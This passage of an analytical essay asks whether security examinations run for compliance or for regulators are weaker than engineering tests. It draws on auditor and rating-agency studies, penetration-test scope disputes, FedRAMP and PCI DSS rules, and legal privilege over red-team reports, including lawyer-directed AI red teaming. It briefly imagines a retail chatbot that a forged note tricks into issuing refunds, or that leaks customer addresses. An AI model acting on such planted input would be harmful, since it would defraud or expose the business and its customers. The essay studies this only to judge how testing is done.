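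Ratings can also be too generous when the readers pay for them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but face rules that make them hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, and a generous rating helps them get around those rules. Although they read and pay for the rating themselves, they have a reason to prefer a lenient one because they need it to satisfy somebody else. A bank that buys a chatbot could be in the same position if its own regulator wanted to see a red-team report. Having the bank pay for the test would then do little to make the test harder.

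### Two teams inside one rating agency

The studies of Gujarat, supply chains and bonds all compare examiners paid by different parties. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang instead compared two teams at the same rating agency, one of the three leading ones. A CDO, or collateralised debt obligation, is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices and sells. Investors in the top slice get paid first, so agencies often gave it their best rating, AAA. But if the loans or bonds tend to fail together, even the top slice can lose money.

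The agency's ratings team graded each new CDO and dealt with the bank that was selling it. A surveillance team then monitored the CDO for investors. Both teams used the same mathematical model, but each had to estimate how good the loans were and how strongly their defaults were linked. Griffin and Tang examined 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007 whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

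The surveillance team was more pessimistic, estimating the link between defaults to be 15% stronger on average. It rated the loans at least one step worse in 37% of CDOs and at least one step better in 10%. Together, these differences raised the estimated risk of the whole pool by about 5%. When Griffin and Tang used the surveillance team's risk estimates with the agency's own standard, they found that about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that should not have received that rating. The agency does not seem to have acted on this information.

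Later downgrades partly supported the surveillance team. CDOs for which it had estimated a stronger link between defaults were more likely to lose their AAA rating. A one-point difference on the researchers' scale doubled the odds of a larger downgrade, but the teams differed by only 0.116 points on average, which implies an increase in the odds of about 9%. The teams' disagreement about loan quality did not predict downgrades.

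Griffin and Tang found the gap even in pools that were already complete when the first team rated them, and in the years before the mortgage crisis of 2007. They checked this because the surveillance team worked later and might have had newer information about the pools' contents or the crisis. The surveillance team probably didn't have better resources, since people in the industry generally believed that ratings analysts were paid more and had more staff.

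This comparison resembles the one between a compliance test and an engineering test. The ratings team's work helped to close a sale, while the other team's was supposed to reveal problems afterwards. However, nobody assigned analysts to the teams at random, and the ratings team also had direct contact with the banks, so the gap could come from either that contact or the difference in purpose.

Banks could also take their business from one agency to another. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA slices of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. If banks had only shopped around for the most favorable rating, the slices with two ratings should have been safer. Competition may have led the agencies to relax their own standards, which the researchers call catering. A second red-team report may likewise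 add little reassurance if the same developer picked both testers and both want its next contract.

### Do honest examiners shift too?

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, are more concerned with auditors who mean to be honest than with those who knowingly invent readings. Their theory of "moral seduction" holds that professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An auditor in this position would believe that a lenient report was accurate.

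Three of the same researchers, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, tested related ideas experimentally in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). They gave 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an investor considering buying into it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

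These auditors had nothing to gain, since the companies were fictional and nobody would hire them again. They also had reasons to be careful. The consent form's title included "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. However, the published figures are compatible with a true gap between the groups of anywhere from about half a percentage point to 15 points. The auditors also estimated what the correct accounts would be, and on that measure the gap was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the company's auditors may have become more lenient, the investor's auditors stricter, or both.

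The result is still some evidence about how intended readers affect auditors. Investors rely on an external auditor's opinion even though the company pays for it. If auditors thought mainly about the people who rely on their work, the two groups should have given similar answers.

A larger difference appeared among forensic experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files and score each offender on two standard scales used to judge the risk of further crimes. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was wider on the scale that left more to the expert's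 judgment.

If red teams are similar, the bias should affect how serious testers say an attack is more than whether they say it works, because anyone can repeat the attack to check that it works. Testers of the retailer's chatbot might agree that the forged note triggers a refund, but call the fault critical or minor depending on who hired them. That would support the claim about safer wording more than the one about easier tests.

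Moore and colleagues also tested whether people can drop a bias when they have a reason to. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. Everyone read the same information about a fictional company, which a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. The advisers reported to their clients, then wrote a valuation that only the researchers would see. They earned a bonus if this valuation came close to the professors' figure.

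The private valuations were still biased. Buyers' advisers valued the company at $9.8 million on average, and sellers' advisers at $17.6 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The researchers had expected money to increase the bias. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for more work from the client. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, but with only 56 advisers spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Money may have influenced what the advisers told their clients. About half of those under the first two pay arrangements endorsed the client's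 own valuation, compared with only 17% of those who hoped for more work. When advisers in this last group suggested a different figure, it usually suited the client even better.

An experiment with another 112 people tested whether personal contact caused the bias. Some advisers chatted with their client first, some only exchanged papers and some never met the client. The advisers' private valuations again favoured the client in every group. Advisers who never met their client seemed less biased ($1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest), but the difference could be due to chance. More than half of all the advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter of all the advisers were that close.

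In both experiments, a neutral reader who rewarded accuracy did not undo the advisers' bias, perhaps because the advisers had already spent time arguing for one side. This fits earlier research on accountability, in which people who had committed to a view mostly gathered arguments for it. A red team that reports to the developer first and then writes a separate report for a regulator may carry the developer's view into the second report without noticing. The effect may be weaker among red teams, though, because their job is to find faults, while the advisers' job was to help one side in a negotiation.

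Moral seduction does not explain the misreporting in Gujarat well. The same audit firms reported more honestly at some plants than at others during the same months, which suggests that they misreported knowingly. Fines or the loss of a certificate can deter an auditor who lies, but Moore and colleagues doubt that such penalties have much effect on one who sincerely believes a biased judgment.

### Which studies separate the reader from the payer?

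The table ranks the main studies by how directly each isolates the effect of the reader, from most to least direct. A higher rank does not mean that a study is stronger in other ways.

| Study | Did the payer or client change? | Did the reader or purpose change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, advisers | No | Yes, from the client to a neutral researcher | Private valuations still favoured the client |
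| Griffin and Tang | No, one agency employed both teams | Partly, from supporting a sale to monitoring | The monitoring team estimated about 5% more risk |
| Murrie and colleagues | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Risk scores differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations |
| Moore and colleagues, auditors | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Approval rates of 29% and 21% |
| Short and colleagues | Yes | No | 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid |
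| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No, investors used the ratings throughout | Ratings rose by a fifth of a category |
| Duflo and colleagues | Yes, along with the choice of auditor, the fee and the checks | No | False compliance reports fell by about 80% |

The adviser experiments come first because each adviser kept the same client while the reader changed. But every adviser wrote for the client before writing for the researchers, so the experiments cannot show how much the reader matters from the start. A better version would have had some advisers write only for the researchers, as neutral readers. Griffin and Tang's study comes second because it compares people who worked for different purposes from the start, although they also differed in when they worked and in their contact with banks.

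The studies of forensic experts and professional auditors rank lower because whoever supposedly hired them was also the first to read their work, so either the hiring or the reader could have caused the shift. In the last three studies, the readers stayed the same, so any difference must come from payment or something that changed with it. Of these three, the supply-chain audits come closest to isolating payment. The Gujarat experiment ranks last even though it has the strongest design of all for measuring dependence on a client, with random assignment and an independent check on the truth.

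## What do penetration-testing disputes show about scope?

In Gujarat, auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants, but in a penetration test, the client has to agree to the scope. A client who wants a clean report can therefore hire a strict tester and leave its weakest systems out of the scope.

Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016), in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, studied how clients and testers reach that agreement. They interviewed 54 people, mostly in the UK. Of these, 32 were from companies that sell security tests, 15 were from organisations that buy them, and the rest were from bodies that set industry standards.

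### From first contact to report

The client usually first fills in a questionnaire about its systems. The testing company then proposes a scope, the two sides may negotiate it over several rounds, and the client signs. A client can narrow the test by leaving out a system or buying less time. Testing companies told Knowles and colleagues that clients chose mainly on price and often did not understand what they needed. One said clients just wanted "a tick in the box" and resented any faults the testers found.

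For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 professional testers, mostly from Central Europe. A typical penetration test took one or two people and five to ten days of work, while a red-team exercise took three or four people and at least 30 days.

The client can also restrict the methods. Many of the companies that Knowles and colleagues interviewed avoided exploiting faults, that is, using them to break in rather than only noting that they seem to be there. One said that most of its clients did not like exploitation, and another described judging "on the balance of probability" whether an attack would succeed. Avoiding exploitation can make a system look safer than it is, because several moderate faults may combine into a serious one, and testers who stop at the first may never reach the second.

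There are also innocent reasons not to exploit a fault. An exploit can crash a service that customers are using, and some companies said that short tests left them no time to check that their attack code was safe. Some clients compromised by refusing to let the tester exploit a fault but supplying a login, so the tester could carry on as if the attack had worked.

Clients may also change the targets when a test includes social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. Testers researched the organisation, chose employees to deceive and sent the client their plan. Several said that clients sometimes returned a different list, for instance replacing a senior executive with more junior staff. A real attacker would choose targets without the client's approval. But Knowles and colleagues do not report why clients made these changes, and embarrassment is only one possible reason.

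Only nine of the 32 people from testing companies said that their reports included a working demonstration, which engineers could use to check a repair. One tester called leaving it out a "business decision". Most companies offered to retest, usually for an extra fee. So a testing company's interest in selling a retest can make its report less useful to engineers, even when no regulator will read it.

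### Narrowing scope to avoid punishment

The clearest complaints about deliberate narrowing concerned the Public Services Network, a British government scheme that connects councils and government departments. Public bodies that wanted to join had to pass a penetration test called an IT Health Check. Several clients told Knowles and colleagues that other organisations in the scheme were intentionally narrowing their tests, because the scheme was punitive and a narrow test was less likely to find anything. Two testers had heard the same.

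One client wanted a broad scope because a single test of everything would cost less than a compulsory test of some systems and a voluntary test of the rest. But any extra faults would have counted against the organisation, making it look worse than others that had tested less. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's prediction that having to disclose what they learn discourages companies from testing, though here the organisation shrinks the test instead of skipping it. Some financial regulators try to avoid the problem by giving banks tests with no pass or fail mark.

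These interviews are weak evidence. The clients were describing what other organisations did, and people may be quicker to see a bad motive in a rival than in themselves. Knowles and colleagues do not say how many clients made the complaint, and they did not compare scopes or count findings. Poor guidance could also explain some of the narrow tests, since the government's advice on scope had only two pages of content.

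*The Validity of Penetration Tests* (Michel, 2017) describes similar behaviour in the United States from the tester's side. Michel, who tested systems for the security company Coalfire, had seen clients exclude the systems that controlled access to everything else, or forbid basic methods of attack. In the most extreme case, a client offered two internet addresses as a test of an entire cloud system. Clients with severely limited tests still received accreditation.

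Michel's explanation resembles the theory of audit capture. Certification lets a company sell in markets otherwise closed to it, and the company chooses and pays its own auditor. The two usually settle the scope before the penetration tester arrives, so even an honest and skilful tester may have little influence over it.

However, Michel also accepts that some organisations set the wrong scope by mistake. Some do not know what is on their own network, and others discover only after the test that they drew the boundary in the wrong place. Testers similarly told Knowles and colleagues that they often came across other companies' systems that the client had not mentioned. Michel gives no numbers and, as a professional tester, has a commercial interest in broader tests.

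The article also compares security testing with the US Air Force's checks on its measuring equipment. A second examiner independently verifies 5% of each technician's work, and a laboratory that falls short can lose its certification and have its past work checked again. This is a backcheck, like the one in Gujarat. Michel knew of no security standard with an equivalent. A backcheck of a penetration test would also need to check the scope, because a second tester confined to the same two addresses would probably find the same few faults.

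### When a narrow scope makes sense

A narrow test can still be demanding. The testers Happe and Cito interviewed described penetration testing as an attempt to break one target thoroughly. Because the target is small, clients often build a separate copy that testers can damage without harming customers. Many clients also switch off firewalls or supply logins and technical details, so that testers don't spend a short test getting past the outer defences. The testers overwhelmingly wanted more inside information, because it saved time and could help them cover more of the system.

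A client can limit the targets while making the attack on them more severe. For example, a retailer that gives testers two weeks and full access to the code to test its refund function has ordered a narrower but harder test than a retailer that gives them a day to test its whole website. To judge whether a scope is too easy, a reader needs to know what the client left out, why, and what access the testers had to the rest. Michel suggests asking these questions about any test, along with how many hours it took and whether its purpose was to sell something.

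### How payment-card rules limit narrowing

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle card payments. In most places it is a condition of doing business rather than a law, but a business that breaks it can face fines. Its scope includes systems that hold or process card data. According to the text reproduced by Cloudaware, it also includes systems that connect to them or could affect their security.

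A business can reduce this scope by separating its card systems from the rest of its network, which is called segmentation. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, considers a system out of scope only if an attacker who took it over still could not affect the security of the card systems. Narrowing the scope this way can protect customers, because an attacker who breaks into the company's ordinary office computers cannot reach customers' card numbers.

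Version 4.0.1 of the standard requires testers to attack the separation to check that it works. Businesses must arrange this at least once a year and after any change to the separation, according to the rule reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks*. Companies that provide services to other businesses must do it every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

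The standard also requires a business to confirm its scope in writing every year and justify whatever it leaves out. Earlier versions also required businesses to check their scope, but assessors did not formally record whether they had done so. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says this check is often the most neglected part of compliance.

These rules make it harder to hide a card system outside the boundary, but the business still draws the boundary before an assessor reviews it. The rules also protect only card data, so a shop can properly leave its staff records out of scope. Employees then learn nothing from a clean report about the safety of their own data.

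### How FedRAMP has changed its approach

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for use by US government agencies. A provider that fails loses access to a large market, so it has a strong reason to prefer an easy test.

FedRAMP's (2022) guidance for penetration tests gave providers little choice over scope. It required testers to cover six routes of attack, including phishing the provider's administrators, breaking in from the internet and using one customer's account to reach another's data. A provider could leave out a route that did not apply, such as an attack through a mobile app if it had no app. Any other omission needed approval from the government official who authorised the service. That approval process could delay authorisation, and the testers could record a provider's refusal to allow an attack as a high-risk finding.

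The guidance also restricted some subtler ways to weaken a test. Testers needed the official's approval to phish a sample of the administrators instead of all of them, and they generally could not test a development copy of the service in place of the live one. If a provider refused a social-engineering test, the testers had to document its reasons. Providers had some protection too, since FedRAMP encouraged them to report proposed tests that seemed "too severe".

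In June 2026, FedRAMP announced that it was dropping most of its fixed requirements. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) argues that a "minimum bar" also becomes a maximum, because almost no providers try to exceed it. If a rule requires a check every 30 days, providers aim for that, even if their commercial service could do it daily.

The persuasion model predicts the same of developers who face a yes-or-no decision. FedRAMP has seen many providers' security plans, so its observation deserves some weight, but the notice includes no figures. Some of the effect may also be in what providers promise rather than in what they do. A provider that checks its systems daily has good reason to promise only a monthly check, because it can then miss a day without breaking a rule.

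FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* now leaves each provider to define how often it runs penetration tests and on which systems. An official must still approve the assessment plan, including its scope, and the results go to FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service. In terms of the persuasion model, the provider now designs the test, but FedRAMP still expects the reader to see that design. This can work only if the officials who read the plan notice what it leaves out.

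FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a related set of rules, is meant to end the separation between testing for compliance and testing for repair. It treats penetration testing as one of several ways to find faults, alongside methods such as automated scans and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report faults). It "strongly discourages" providers from having a separate compliance department look for faults just for FedRAMP, unless that department takes its data directly from the teams that maintain the service.

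If providers follow this advice, the regulator will see results from the same tests their engineers rely on. That should make it harder for providers to run an easy test for the regulator and a harder one in private. But engineers will also know that a regulator may read about what they find, which could discourage them from looking. It is not yet clear which effect is larger, because the rules don't become mandatory until December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 2027.

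### The lawsuits against Trustwave

Disputes over scope seldom become public because testing contracts usually require secrecy. Two lawsuits against the security company Trustwave are exceptions. Neither concerns a penetration test, but both raise the question of who is responsible when an examiner misses something.

Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, hired Trustwave in 2013 to investigate a theft of customers' card data. In a 2015 complaint in federal court in Nevada, Affinity said Trustwave had reported the breach as contained. A penetration test by another firm then found suspicious activity, and a second investigation concluded that the breach had continued. Affinity accused Trustwave of examining only a small part of its systems. Trustwave disputed the allegations.

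If Affinity's account is right, the case shows that a narrow examination can falsely reassure a client. It is poor evidence that clients narrow scope to get a clean report, because Affinity had an obvious interest in finding the intruders and blamed Trustwave for not looking widely enough. The complaint also gives only Affinity's side. Deciding who was at fault would require knowing what the contract asked Trustwave to examine and what access Affinity gave it.

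The other lawsuit bears more directly on compliance evidence. Trustwave had certified that Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, met PCI DSS. Heartland announced in 2009 that criminals had broken into its systems and stolen card data. In 2018, two of its insurers, Lexington and Beazley, sued Trustwave in Illinois to recover about $30 million they had paid out. They argued that Trustwave had failed to detect the weaknesses and should not have certified the company. Trustwave denied responsibility.

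A certified company can be breached even if its assessment was broad enough, because the assessor may have missed a fault that was in scope or the company may have changed its systems afterward. The Heartland case would support the suspicion about scope only if the attackers had entered through something that Heartland had persuaded Trustwave to leave out. The insurers' central complaint, however, was about the quality of the assessment.

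Lawsuits like these could make later tests more or less thorough. An examiner who might have to pay for a missed fault has a reason to look harder, but also a reason to write a contract that covers less. The client may also respond, for example by having its lawyers commission the next report.

### The arrests in Iowa

On the night of September 11, 2019, sheriff's deputies arrested two Coalfire testers inside the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa. The state court administration had hired Coalfire to test the courts' security, including several buildings. The testers had a letter of authorisation, but the building belonged to the county, and the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors charged the two men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020. The testers later sued, and the county settled.

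The two sides disagreed about both methods and authority. Court officials said they had not intended the test to include forced entry at night, while Coalfire maintained that its employees had acted within the contract. A scope can be too vague as well as too narrow, and in this case the vagueness harmed the testers.

Testers outside Iowa faced the same risk. When a test involved someone else's systems, most of the companies that Knowles and colleagues interviewed preferred simply to have the client sign a statement that it had the authority to approve the test. One said it was "too time-consuming to check it all". For work abroad, companies relied on the client to know the local law and took care to stay within the agreed scope.

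The Iowa case suggests that legal risk can also make testers cautious. A tester who could spend the night in jail over an ambiguous sentence may choose the safest reading of every contract, whether the report is for engineers or a regulator. Clear permission for aggressive methods may therefore be as important as a long list of targets. The case is not evidence that compliance work leads to softer tests, because nobody seems to have limited the test to get a better report.

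### What happens when someone tests more broadly?

The best evidence that compliance tests are too narrow would come from organisations that had passed one and then faced a broader test. Michel writes that such stories are common among penetration testers, with a company that has an accredited system hiring new testers, giving them a wider scope and being confused when they break in. These stories probably overstate the problem, since testers have less reason to repeat stories where the broader test found nothing new.

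The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team assessments for organisations that ask for them, and it sometimes publishes an account without naming the organisation. An account from February 2023 describes how its team broke into a large infrastructure organisation with good defences and moved between several of its sites. The staff did not notice, even when the team tried to provoke a response. A test limited to finding faults in a list of systems could have missed the staff's failure to detect the attack.

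An account from November 2024 describes how the CISA team entered another infrastructure organisation through a web shell, a small program that lets someone control a server remotely. A different company had left it there after an earlier security assessment. The team then took control of the organisation's main network. This shows that an organisation can remain badly exposed after an assessment, and that an assessment can even create a weakness. However, it doesn't show that the earlier company had worked under a narrow scope or for a regulator. CISA also chooses which assessments to publish, and a successful attack has more lessons for other organisations than a failed one.

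Vendors' data cover more tests but support weaker comparisons. Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019) covers 180 penetration tests that the company sold. Testers who started from the internet reached the client's internal network in about 21% of tests. Those who set out to compromise the internal network, usually from a computer already connected to it, gained administrator control in about 76%. So a client who orders only a test from the internet will often get a reassuring result but learn little about what an intruder could do once inside.

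These percentages measure different kinds of success and come from different clients. Rapid7 also does not separate tests bought for compliance from the rest. Its figures do show broad agreement on at least one limit to scope, since attacks meant to knock a service offline were usually forbidden whatever the test was for.

Even two tests of the same organisation would be difficult to compare. By Happe and Cito's figures, a red-team exercise takes at least three times as many days of work as a penetration test, so it might find more faults just because more work went into it. It might also report fewer, because a red team tries to reach one objective, such as a particular server, and can ignore every weakness that doesn't help, while a penetration tester tries to list them all. A fair comparison would give both teams the same time and access, and count the faults each found outside the other's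 scope.

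## What changes when lawyers and courts may read the report?

Anyone who sues a company in the United States can usually demand its relevant documents before trial. A red-team report can be among the most damaging, because it shows what the company knew about its faults and when. Suppose testers find that the retailer's chatbot will reveal one customer's address to another, and the engineers postpone fixing it. If a thief later uses the fault to collect addresses, the customers' lawyers can cite the report as evidence that the retailer knew about it. A list of recommended repairs carries a similar risk, since a company that makes three of nine repairs has a written record of the six it skipped.

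Legal privilege protects certain communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. In the US it has two main forms. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to a technical expert whom the lawyer needs in order to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither form protects the underlying facts, so opposing lawyers can still question employees about what the system does.

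A company can't make an ordinary engineering report secret just by sending it to a lawyer. Judges ask why the report exists, and many refuse protection if the company would have wanted much the same report without any legal threat. Repair advice and wide circulation among technical staff make a report more useful to engineers, but they also suggest an ordinary business purpose, which tends to weaken the claim to privilege.

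### How lawyers direct breach investigations

The main study of how companies respond to this problem is *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). It draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. Most questions were about investigations after a break-in, when a lawyer often hires the investigators and coordinates the whole response.

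None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it "would have to document all the screw ups". When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped shape it. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

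Several lawyers particularly wanted to keep recommendations out of writing, and many thought a spoken briefing was enough. Investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block, and that the person who hears the advice may leave the company before acting on it. Without a document, technical staff also find it harder to persuade managers to pay for repairs. Some lawyers passed on the recommendations themselves, but investigators said details were lost when they did.

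The lawyers' control affected the scope of the work as well as the wording. Investigators were wary of suggesting tests beyond those the lawyers had requested, because a few law firms controlled much of the available business. One called the lawyer "the most important client". This resembles audit capture, except that the investigator depends on the company's lawyer, whose interests may differ from its engineers'.

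Interviews cannot show how common these practices are, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more attacks. Investigators have a commercial reason to favour long reports, because their recommendations can lead to more work for them. Some lawyers complained that the recommendations they saw were boilerplate or included things the client had already done. But several lawyers shared the investigators' concern that spoken advice was not enough, even though written advice made the lawyers' job harder.

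### The Capital One ruling

In 2019, an intruder stole the personal data of about 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The day after it discovered the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report, which it sent to Debevoise first, explained how the intruder got in, which defences had failed and what the bank should repair. Customers then sued the bank and asked for the report.

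A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's forensic report in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order on June 25, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. The dispute before the district judge concerned only work-product protection. Capital One needed to show that the prospect of a lawsuit was the "driving force" behind the report, and that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without that prospect.

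The law firm Willkie (2020) lists four facts that counted against the bank. The bank had a long-standing relationship with Mandiant, the new contract covered the same services as the old one, the bank had recorded Mandiant's fee as a "business-critical" expense rather than a legal one, and it had circulated the report widely. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the readers included about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

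The ruling appears to have changed lawyers' habits. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of their investigations produced a written report before the ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. That is a single estimate, but other lawyers also described writing less. Some began hiring investigators with no previous connection to the client, who then had to learn its network during an emergency.

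Law firms gave similar advice in public. Hinshaw's *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?* suggests considering whether the investigator should write a report at all. In *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025), the blogger Dissent passes on another firm's advice to give important updates by phone, because emails are easy to forward. Debevoise, which had represented Capital One, tells companies in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) to pay investigators from the legal budget and keep repair work out of the scope. It warns that sending the report to business and technical teams weakens the claim to privilege.

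### Later rulings

Most later rulings have been similar. In 2021, a court ordered Clark Hill, a law firm that had suffered an attack, to hand over its investigators' report, even though the firm had shared it only with selected leaders, its technical staff and the FBI. The convenience-store chain Rutter's lost a similar dispute that year. According to the law firm Bracewell (2021), Rutter's hired lawyers on the day it received two security alerts, and they immediately brought in an investigator. But the investigator's contract was to find out whether a breach had happened, which made it harder to argue that the company was preparing for a lawsuit. A red team has the same difficulty, because it usually starts work without knowing what it will find.

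Courts ordered companies to disclose their reports in nine of the twelve cases since 2015 discussed in Jenner & Block's *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*. The companies that kept their reports private had run two separate investigations, one to advise the lawyers and one to find and repair the cause. The best-known example is the retailer Target, which ran its second investigation because the payment-card companies required one. None of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ran two investigations mainly to protect privilege. They considered it too costly and unnecessary.

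A more recent decision about the company FirstEnergy may help companies keep reports private. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026), the court held that an investigation can serve business purposes without losing protection, as long as it would have taken a substantially different form without the threat of a lawsuit. Sharing only the conclusions with an auditor or regulator doesn't automatically give up protection for the analysis behind them. If other courts agree, companies will have less reason to hide findings from their own engineers. But the case did not concern a data breach, and the lawyers who wrote the article, who defend companies in such lawsuits, expect opponents to resist applying it to one.

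### Tests before anything has gone wrong

Red teams usually work before an attack, when privilege is hardest to claim. A company can rarely say it expects a lawsuit over a breach that hasn't happened, and security testing is a normal part of running a business. After a breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court called the audits "normal business functions" and said having lawyers supervise them made no difference.

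Work that helps a lawyer judge whether a company is obeying a rule is an exception. In a case about the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected communications with a consultant who had helped the company's lawyer assess compliance with the payment-card standard PCI DSS. A company may therefore find it easier to keep a legal compliance review private than a general search for faults. But if the company shows the review to a customer or regulator as evidence of compliance, it may lose the privilege.

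Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers mostly affected the wording of reports on these earlier tests. One lawyer removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language", another told testers to leave a terrible assessment as a draft, and a third said that the most negative reports never reached the client. The lawyers defended this by saying that testers often exaggerate risks to sell more services. Almost everyone in the study thought that fear of disclosure had little effect on companies' security efforts before a breach. So for ordinary security tests, the interviews support the claim about safer wording better than the claim about easier tests.

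### AI red teaming directed by lawyers

Some lawyers now recommend a similar arrangement for AI. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke advise companies to have outside lawyers run the red-team test, or at least hire and direct the testers. They say the contract should state that the purpose is legal advice, and the report should connect its findings to specific legal risks. They also advise that only employees who need the results to deal with those risks should see them, and that a different team should do ordinary testing for the business.

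Eichen and colleagues think privilege would probably hold if a test's main purpose were to learn whether a system broke the law, for example by discriminating against job applicants or copying protected text. They think it would be harder to claim for a general test of the system's performance. This gives a company a reason to organise its most confidential tests around existing laws. Testers who do so may miss harms that no law yet covers, including the surprising faults that engineers most need to hear about.

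Splitting the work in two could also weaken the ordinary test. Engineers would still get its full report, but a court probably could too. A cautious company might therefore reserve the harshest attacks for the lawyers' team and give its engineers the results of a milder test. This is a prediction from the incentives, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of test.

Privilege also makes it riskier to publish results. Eichen and colleagues warn that releasing even a summary could expose the full report, especially if the company released only the favourable parts. In 2023, a New Jersey court reached a similar conclusion in a data breach case, where a company had given a summary of its investigation to businesses that might sue it. Eichen and colleagues write that the safest course is to tell regulators and the public nothing about the red teaming, or as little as possible.

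When Eichen and colleagues wrote, President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force and no court had ruled on privilege for AI red teaming. A court may have ruled since. Meta's internal chatbot tests were used as evidence in New Mexico's lawsuit, so developers can't assume that their own tests will stay private. But that doesn't show how a judge would treat a test that lawyers had directed from the start.

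Law firms also sell red teaming. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes testing a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and an assistant for office staff, all for large companies. The firm's lawyers try to make each system produce answers that could break laws on consumer protection, privacy or medical practice. DLA Piper has an alliance with Scale AI to combine these tests with technical attacks.

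DLA Piper's account suggests that lawyers can find faults that engineers miss. A chatbot may work as its designers intended and still give unlawful medical advice. The firm also reports that technical teams often said a change had not touched a system's safeguards, but tests showed that the safeguards had weakened. These examples come from marketing material, which gives no count of faults and names no clients, but they are still a reason not to assume that a lawyer's test is easy.

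DLA Piper recommends testing early and repeatedly alongside the development team, and it uses its findings to suggest fixes. That is good engineering practice, but it could make privilege harder to claim under the reasoning in the data-breach cases. A company that hires such a firm may have to choose between involving its engineers closely and keeping the results private.

### Would companies test less without privilege?

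The case for privilege is that it could lead companies to find more faults, even though fewer people would hear about each one. Without it, a company that must hand over any list of faults may decide not to look for them, as the theory of disclosure duties predicts, or may run the test but write nothing down. Either way, its engineers would learn less than they could from a private report that only a few of them may read. Testers may also be more candid when they don't expect an opponent's lawyer to quote them. And lawyers can help to get faults repaired, since a board may take a warning about legal liability more seriously than a request from the technical staff.

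Many critics of the current rules accept part of this argument. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* says the rules discourage companies from producing useful security findings and limit how they can use the findings they have. It calls on Congress to create a new privilege for investigations after a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues also propose one, which would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved and would still hold if the company shared the report with insurers or regulators. In return, companies would have to disclose standard evidence about each breach.

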